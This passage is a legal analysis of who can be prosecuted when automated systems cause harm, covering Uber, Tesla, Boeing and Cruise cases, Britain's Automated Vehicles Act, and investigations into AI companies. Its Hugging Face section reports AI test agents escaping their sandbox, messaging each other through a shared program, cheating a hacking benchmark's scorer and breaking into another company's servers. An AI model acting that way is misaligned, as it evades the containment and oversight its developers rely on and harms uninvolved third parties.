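How directly a decision leads to a death affects whom prosecutors charge and with what crime. Kaluza and Vidrine were on the rig on the day of the explosion, and nobody above them at BP faced charges over the deaths. Rainey was charged over his later statements about the size of the oil spill. At Volkswagen, the link between decisions and deaths was so indirect that homicide was never a realistic charge. Engineers had written software that reduced a car's emissions when it detected an official test. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States, but nobody could identify the victims. Prosecutors could prove fraud without identifying them. An American judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who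 had helped develop the software, to 40 months in prison, and in 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers.

National law probably matters most for the heads of large companies. Under Article 40 of Italy's penal code, failing to prevent a result you have a legal duty to prevent is equivalent to causing it. Italian prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to bring criminal cases, so they have less freedom than American prosecutors to settle with a company without charging its managers. In the ThyssenKrupp case, the prosecution relied on Espenhahn's decision to postpone spending on fire protection at a plant the company intended to close. The first court convicted him of murder for accepting the risk of a fatal fire, but the appeal courts reduced this to manslaughter.

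The Viareggio case shows how slow this system can be. A freight train carrying liquefied gas derailed and exploded, destroying a neighbourhood. Il Giornale's *Strage di Viareggio, Moretti in carcere* describes how Italy's highest court twice sent the case back to the appeal court in Florence and ruled that some charges had expired. Manslaughter was among them, which left Moretti convicted of causing the disaster but not the 32 deaths. Sky TG24's *Strage di Viareggio, definitive le condanne. Moretti andrà in carcere* (2026) reports that the highest court finally confirmed his five-year sentence on 25 June 2026.

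Despite his seniority, Moretti received a shorter sentence than two managers at GATX Rail, the company that owned the tank wagon. They each received six years, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Strage di Viareggio, condanne definitive*. Moretti's lawyers had asked for a one-third reduction, which would have brought his sentence below four years and kept him out of prison, but the Florence judges allowed only a ninth. According to Controradio's *Strage di Viareggio*, the reduction was for compensation paid to the victims, but the payment had come late and from a third party.

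First verdicts in Italy can also be overturned on appeal. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the L'Aquila earthquake. Two years later, an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. Castellucci's 12-year sentence over the Morandi bridge collapse could also change.

In the seven cases in the table that reached a final judgment, the median wait for that judgment was more than eight years. AI companies replace their models far more often than every eight years. If an AI prosecution took as long, investigators would need to secure the exact version of the model, its test results and the staff's messages soon after the death. Otherwise, experts might not be able to reproduce the failure at trial.

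## Who is charged when an automated system kills someone?

When an automated vehicle kills someone, American prosecutors have tended to charge the person behind the wheel. They did so after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and after a Tesla on Autopilot killed two people in 2019. They charged no one who had designed either system or approved its use. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed the pilots along with their passengers, prosecutors charged the company and one employee, but only with deceiving a regulator.

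### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software. Behind the wheel was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, whose job was to take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

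| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
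| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software recognised an emergency, it waited a full second before acting, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, and the car hit Herzberg at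 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies thought that the two systems' radars would interfere and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

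Disabling those brakes resembles removing the dose limit in the hospital example, except that Uber had a technical reason and was relying on the safety driver instead. Uber did little to make sure she was watching the road. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. From the footage they did check, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban in less than a year, and the company dismissed nine of them. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

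### Why the prosecutor cleared Uber

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked Yavapai County to decide whether to bring charges. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office offered no further explanation.

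Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. In her letter, she did not discuss whether any of the company's managers might be guilty. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

A negligent homicide case against an Uber manager would have been difficult but arguable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, so it could hardly call Herzberg's behaviour unforeseeable. It also knew that some operators used their phones. A prosecutor could have argued that a manager who removed the second operator and didn't monitor the remaining one had left pedestrians with almost no protection from a distracted operator.

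However, the prosecutor would have needed one person who was responsible for enough of these decisions and had personally been grossly negligent. The NTSB described organisational failings, and its investigations do not assign legal blame. Any manager on trial would also have pointed to Vasquez, who had completed three weeks of training and was supposed to be watching the road.

The case against Vasquez was much simpler. Her phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she had looked down for nearly a third of the drive. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

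Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to ABC15, that charge carried a minimum of one year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead and received three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

### Kevin Aziz Riad

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot near Los Angeles in December 2019 when his car left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

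Los Angeles prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first American driver to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system. He pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison but received two years' probation, including 90 days of house arrest.

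In December 2023 a judge ordered Riad to pay more than $23,000 in restitution. On the same day, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix the system meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. A lawyer for one victim's family said in Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) that the recall would probably have prevented the crash if it confined Autopilot to controlled-access highways. He had a reason to say this because he was suing Tesla, but his point is fair. Although Riad should have braked, Tesla could have stopped Autopilot from working on roads with traffic lights.

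Civil juries can divide responsibility for a death, but a criminal court must decide whether each defendant committed the whole offence. In August 2025 a civil jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible for another fatal Autopilot crash and the driver two-thirds responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal.

### Boeing and its chief technical pilot

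Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to MCAS.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, worth about $2.5 billion, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing kept to the terms.

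Prosecutors then charged one of the two employees, Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot. They said he had misled the FAA about how much training pilots would need. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane (CBS News, *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). His lawyers called him a scapegoat for officials at Boeing and the FAA (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). They also said Boeing's engineers had not told him they had made MCAS more powerful. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of all four remaining counts.

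If Forkner's defence was true, he dealt with the regulator without knowing about the change, and the engineers who knew about it did not deal with the regulator. Boeing had already admitted in its agreement that Forkner and a colleague deceived the FAA, but that admission did not bind Forkner, and the jury still had to be sure of his own guilt. Likewise, an AI company's settlement would be a weak basis for convicting one of its engineers.

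Boeing has also avoided a conviction. Its agreement was two days from expiring in January 2024 when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, as the families' lawyer recounted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. That May, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024.

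After President Trump took office, the Department stopped insisting on a guilty plea, and in May 2025 it signed a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor had written that Boeing's crime might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history. He thought the new deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but concluded he had no power to block it and dismissed the charge in November 2025.

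The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026, holding that victims' rights law did not allow it to review the merits of the dismissal. Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court declined in May to rehear the case.

Prosecutors had defended the deal partly by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Their concern is surprising because Boeing had admitted the facts in 2021 and agreed to plead guilty in 2024, though Forkner's quick acquittal gave that concern some basis.

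### What Cruise left out

The robotaxi company Cruise got into trouble over what it told regulators about a crash. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator did not mention the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise paid the regulator a $1.5 million penalty. The company also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any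 Cruise employees.

A false report is much easier to prove than a reckless design. Prosecutors could compare Cruise's report with its own video of the crash, without having to decide how safe a robotaxi should be or who caused the woman's injuries. Stewart Parnell's false certificates about peanuts gave prosecutors a similar advantage.

### Does blame fall on the nearest human?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. This may have happened to Vasquez and Riad. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish thinks a human operator can likewise absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of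 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

The Tempe case fits only part of this argument. Vasquez had working brakes and enough time to use them. She broke her employer's rule on phones, and Arizona law bans watching video while driving. Riad had the same duty as any driver to stop at a red light. Both had real control and failed to use it, so prosecutors had good reason to charge them even if other people were also at fault.

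Elish is more persuasive about what happened to everyone else. The NTSB cited research showing that humans are very bad at monitoring automation and are less likely to notice failures when they are rarer. A company that puts one person in a nearly self-driving car for hours should therefore expect that person's attention to drift. That doesn't excuse an operator who streams a television show, but it makes the company's decision to rely on her harder to defend. Prosecutors charged only the operator, although Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

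Prosecutors tend to charge the operator partly because they must prove every element of the crime against the same person, which is usually easier with a driver who ignores the road than with anyone at the company. A case in which the operator was paying attention and still had no time to react would be a better test of Elish's argument. Charging that operator too would be hard to explain except as scapegoating.

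Boeing does not fit the theory neatly. The company's chief executive suggested in 2019 that the pilots had not fully followed procedures, which is the kind of blame Elish describes. But the pilots were dead, and prosecutors charged the company. Forkner was the employee who had dealt with the regulator, which put him closest to the alleged lie, but he was not operating anything.

No prosecutor in any country is publicly known to have charged an engineer or executive in 2025 or 2026 over a death caused by an automated vehicle, though a case in a local court could easily go unnoticed abroad. The closest convictions were probably those of four Volkswagen managers and engineers, who were convicted of fraud in Germany in 2025.

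### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament tried to settle in advance who is to blame with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act applies to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, which must be able to travel safely and legally without a human monitoring them. While the self-driving feature is on, anyone in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, so they would not be guilty of dangerous driving if it ran a red light. They are still responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and must stay fit to take over.

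The vehicle can ask the user to take control, but it must give them enough time to do so and deal safely with the situation if they don't. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact, like the one in Tempe, would not give the user enough time.

An "authorised self-driving entity", which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, becomes responsible for how the vehicle drives. It must keep the vehicle up to the safety standard. If it fails to, the government can fine the entity or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. Robotaxis with no user-in-charge will also need a licensed operator. The entity does not commit a crime under the Act merely because its software drives badly, so a prosecutor would have to rely on manslaughter or health and safety law.

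The Act's most serious offences for companies are giving the government false or misleading information relevant to vehicle safety and withholding such information when required to provide it. A senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence is also guilty. So is the "nominated individual", the person the company has named as responsible for the information it provides, unless they exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. The maximum sentence for an individual is two years in prison, or 14 years if the company concealed a heightened risk that then led to a death or serious injury.

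These rules would not have protected Vasquez or Riad. Uber's car was an experimental vehicle that needed a safety driver, and Autopilot needed constant supervision, so neither would have qualified as self-driving. The immunity applies when the government has told drivers they may stop watching the road. Drivers who must supervise an imperfect system, the group Elish worries about most, remain liable.

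Cruise's conduct is closer to what the Act was meant to cover. Omitting the dragging from a report would probably be an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. The 14-year maximum would not apply to the original injury, because the woman was hurt before Cruise wrote the report. It could apply if another Cruise car later dragged someone in the same way.

If a similar law covered the hospital example, hiding the three dangerous doses from the regulator could expose those responsible to 14 years in prison. The chief executive who saw only a green tick would probably escape, because she didn't know about the concealment or agree to it. The nominated individual would have to show due diligence. If the company had nominated the safety lead, who knew about the doses but had no control over what it sent to the regulator, the Act's approach could create another crumple zone, this time for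 a more senior employee.

The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to decide how much diligence a nominated individual must show.

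## Has anyone at an AI company been investigated or charged?

Prosecutors in Florida, Arizona and France have opened criminal investigations involving AI companies, but as of December 2026 none of them was publicly known to have charged anyone with releasing, testing or running an unsafe AI system. There were also no known federal charges over the best-documented incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One OpenAI employee faces an unrelated federal charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

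### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents being tested ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking so it could measure what the models could do without them.

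Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to control its access to the internet. But the agents could download software through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted for that purpose, and they learned to use it to leave each other messages and to get online. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories.

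The agents were trying to score well on the test. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours agents had found a way to cheat on ExploitGym, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would focus on what the staff knew.

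| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, a team noticed forbidden internet access and use of the message board |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in and took Artifactory offline |
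| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after making security changes |
| 8–10 July | Got online again and found Hugging Face credentials | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face, and they stopped ExploitGym |

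Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the responders who investigated the June alert had identified it. As in the hospital example, the people who knew most may not have made the decision.

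The independent investigation reveals little about this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three people who spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. All three warnings in the table came before that period. A criminal investigator would start earlier and ask who approved the restart on 7 July and what colleagues had told that person.

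OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. Anthropic has disclosed that its models hacked three organisations during testing, and Meta and Google have reported similar incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*

### What the federal hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, is the main federal law against hacking. Four of its offences could apply to the break-in.

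| Provision | Conduct | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage | Maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intent | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 if aggravated |
| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting code or commands that damage a computer | No access needed, but the person must knowingly cause the transmission | Intent | 10 years |
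| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and damaging it | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent | None | 1 year |

The 10-year and 5-year maximums for damage apply only if the harm is serious enough, for example if it costs the victims at least $5,000 in a year. That loss would probably be easy to show, because it includes the cost of responding to the break-in.

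The main obstacle is intent. When Congress revised the Act in 1986, it changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in the access offence, and a Senate committee explained that the access had to be the person's "conscious objective". OpenAI wanted its agents to break into computers, but only the test targets it had authorised them to attack. It may have been reckless about the risk to other computers, but that is not the same as intending to access them. The offence in (a)(5)(A) seems to fit the facts even less, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted to damage Hugging Face's systems.

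It matters less that the agents acted on their own. Federal law treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit a criminal act as if he had done it himself, even if the other party is innocent. An engineer who told an agent to steal files from Hugging Face could hardly blame the agent. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student had released a program that copied itself across the early internet without further instructions and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He had not wanted it to do damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required him to intend only the access, not the damage.

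A law firm's article published by Mondaq (2026) argues that AI companies could be liable under the Act, citing *Morris* and a civil case in which Porsche sent cars a software update that allegedly damaged them. But Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and Porsche meant its update to reach those cars, so neither case shows that a break-in counts as intentional when the company did not plan it.

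A judge might read "intentionally" more loosely, so that knowledge is enough. The prosecutor would then have to prove that somebody at OpenAI was practically certain the agents would enter another company's computers. An incident in May hinted at this, when agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. It would matter a great deal whether any employee knew about that incident before the tests resumed in July. OpenAI says its staff connected the agents with the July attack only a week after it ended, which would mean nobody could have knowingly let it continue. Internal messages might support or contradict that account.

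Recklessness would be easier to prove. OpenAI was testing models' ability to hack, with safeguards off, in an environment that similar agents had already escaped. It resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory. The defence would say that OpenAI had removed the shared credential the agents relied on and blocked the flaws it knew about, and that the agents then found one nobody had known about. It would add that companies run these tests to make their models safer. A jury could reasonably side with either party, though the speed of the restart looks bad for OpenAI.

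However, under (a)(5)(B) recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Access must also be intentional under (a)(5)(C), although that provision requires no guilty state of mind about the damage. Reckless testing is therefore not a crime under the Act by itself, though bills introduced in 2026 would change the law.

Convicting the company would not be much easier than convicting an individual. Respondeat superior requires a crime by an employee, and an AI agent is not an employee. Some federal courts have let juries combine what several employees knew, but that does not help much when the offence requires intent. The Act would not fit the hospital example any better, because the hospitals had authorised the agent to control their pumps.

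### Would federal prosecutors bring a case?

Former federal prosecutors and officials disagree about whether the Justice Department could bring a case. Michael Zweiback, who led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. He said that if an agent escaped and caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of these companies intended the break-ins. Even if an agent acted intentionally, he doubts that a court would attribute its intent to the company.

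Raj has the better argument about this Act. Zweiback may be right that prosecutors could investigate, but recklessness alone is not enough for any of the four offences. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The analogy works well for a civil claim, or for manslaughter if somebody died, but Hugging Face lost only data and control of its systems.

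As with Cruise, prosecutors would have a simpler case if someone at OpenAI had lied to federal investigators about an incident, but there is no public evidence that anyone has.

Federal officials have shown little interest in prosecuting AI companies for accidents. In September 2026 FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that autonomous attacks were "the new frontier". When Senator Josh Hawley questioned him, Patel said the FBI should go after people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but could not punish people for lawfully creating something that a criminal later altered. That is a reasonable worry about misuse, but no outside criminal was involved in the Hugging Face attack. The FBI had not announced an investigation when the Associated Press reported Patel's remarks, though according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after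 AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026), the bureau had heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

Attorney General Todd Blanche has been less specific, saying the Department did not plan to regulate AI but would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI labs were asking for. Refusing an exemption would preserve the companies' existing liability but would not make reckless testing a crime.

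On 2 June 2026, before the break-in, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Prosecutors must still prove the state of mind that the Act requires, because an executive order cannot change a statute. The usual time limit for federal charges is five years, so a later administration with different priorities could bring a case over the July attack until 2031.

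### The state investigations

State attorneys general have been more active, but mostly in civil law. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI broke its consumer protection laws. Delaware has served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The state is seeking a court order and fines of $2,500 per violation, but the suit cannot lead to prison for anyone.

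California's complaint could still interest a criminal prosecutor. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state also says OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* describes the state's central allegation, that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to use a flawed test environment for models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. This objection might help OpenAI show that its practices were normal, but it also suggests that the whole industry knows about the danger.

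Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. The investigation covers OpenAI and other companies she would not name. Mayes said her office was examining whether companies were breaking state law on an ongoing basis. If agents kept infiltrating banks after the companies learned of it, prosecutors would find it much easier to prove knowledge than for the first break-in.

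Arizona may also have a more useful statute in its computer tampering law, section 13-2316. One part covers a person who acts without authority and recklessly disrupts computer services, and it does not mention intentional access. A prosecutor could try to apply it to a company whose agents took a bank's systems offline. If the agents only looked at accounts, the prosecutor would probably have to use parts of the law that require knowledge. Mayes has not said which offences she has in mind.

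### Florida and the university shooting

In April 2026 Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over what ChatGPT told a user. The user, Phoenix Ikner, was arrested for an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured several others. State prosecutors reviewed his conversations with ChatGPT, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*.

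Prosecutors would find it hard to base a homicide charge on those conversations. Under Florida law, people who help or encourage a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, but only if they intended the crime to happen. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would be a more plausible charge, because it requires reckless disregard for human life rather than an intent to kill, but the defence would argue that the gunman's own decision caused the deaths.

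The case would be stronger if an employee had seen the conversations before the shooting and done nothing. OpenAI sometimes reports dangerous users. In another Florida case, it alerted the FBI to a man who had used ChatGPT to describe violent plans against his former partner. If nobody at OpenAI saw Ikner's conversations, prosecutors would have to rely on more general warnings that ChatGPT might encourage violence, which are much less closely connected to a particular killing than the test results in the hospital example.

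Separately from the criminal investigation, Uthmeier filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, reports Uthmeier's claim that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision while the case continues.

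Altman could lose that case without having committed a crime. Texas has also sued him and the company under its consumer protection law, as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports. Neither suit makes him a criminal suspect, but if the states obtain internal warnings that he read, prosecutors could later use them as evidence of what he knew.

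### Elon Musk and the French investigation

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, is the executive closest to a formal criminal accusation over an AI product. In February 2026, French police searched the Paris office of his social network, X. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the suspected offences included letting Grok create sexualised images of women and children. Investigators were also examining Grok's posts denying the Holocaust and whether X had promoted far-right content.

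Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not attend. On 7 May they opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. They asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). If Musk and Yaccarino ignored a summons, the judges could issue warrants that would also place them under formal investigation.

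This step, *mise en examen*, comes earlier than an American indictment, though English-language newspapers sometimes translate it as being charged. The judges need serious or consistent evidence that the person may have taken part in an offence. They then continue investigating and may drop the case or send it to trial. In late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling, in a forthcoming book, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk*). By December, there was no public report that the judges had agreed.

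Unlike in a prosecution over a fatal accident, some of the images in the French case may be illegal in themselves. Prosecutors do not have to show that Grok might hurt somebody, but they must still connect Musk personally with an offence. Evidence that he knew Grok was producing illegal images and chose to leave the feature on would help them most. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon have sued over similar images under consumer protection law, according to Boursorama's *La Virginie et l'Oregon poursuivent SpaceX d'Elon Musk*. Those suits are civil and target SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026.

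## Why did SB 1047 lose its criminal penalties?

California's SB 1047 would have required AI executives to certify under penalty of perjury that their companies were following safety rules, so an executive who knowingly lied could have gone to jail. Perjury was the bill's only criminal penalty, and none of its main drafts made it a crime to release an unsafe model. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury clause in August 2024 after technology investors claimed that developers could be jailed for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. That claim was mostly wrong, but dropping the clause was an easy way to answer it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, for other reasons.

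### What developers had to certify

By July 2024 the bill applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety and security protocol, test whether a model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and report to a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

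LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists 12 versions of the bill. The perjury clause expanded in the spring and disappeared in August.

| Version | What the developer certified under penalty of perjury | Who had to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February and 8 April | Its reasons for concluding, before training, that the model would not have a hazardous capability | Not specified |
| 16 April | Its reasons for claiming a similar exemption, and its compliance each year | For the yearly certification, the chief technology officer or someone more senior |
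| 3 July | Its compliance each year, and again within 30 days of a model's first release | The same for the yearly certification; not specified for the other |
| Final bill | Nothing | The same officers signed an unsworn statement |

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), exempted developers from most of its duties if they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in advance. Perjury applied only to their explanation of how they had ruled these out. The 8 April text also protected developers who misjudged this in good faith, provided they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied with the other rules. An Assembly committee later proposed removing the exemption, according to a California Assembly analysis.

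The California Legislature's July text required the company to describe, in its yearly certification, the critical harms its model might reasonably cause and to assess the risk that its safety protocol would not prevent them. The company also had to explain how the signing officer had checked that it was complying, including which documents the officer had reviewed and what testing supported the certification.

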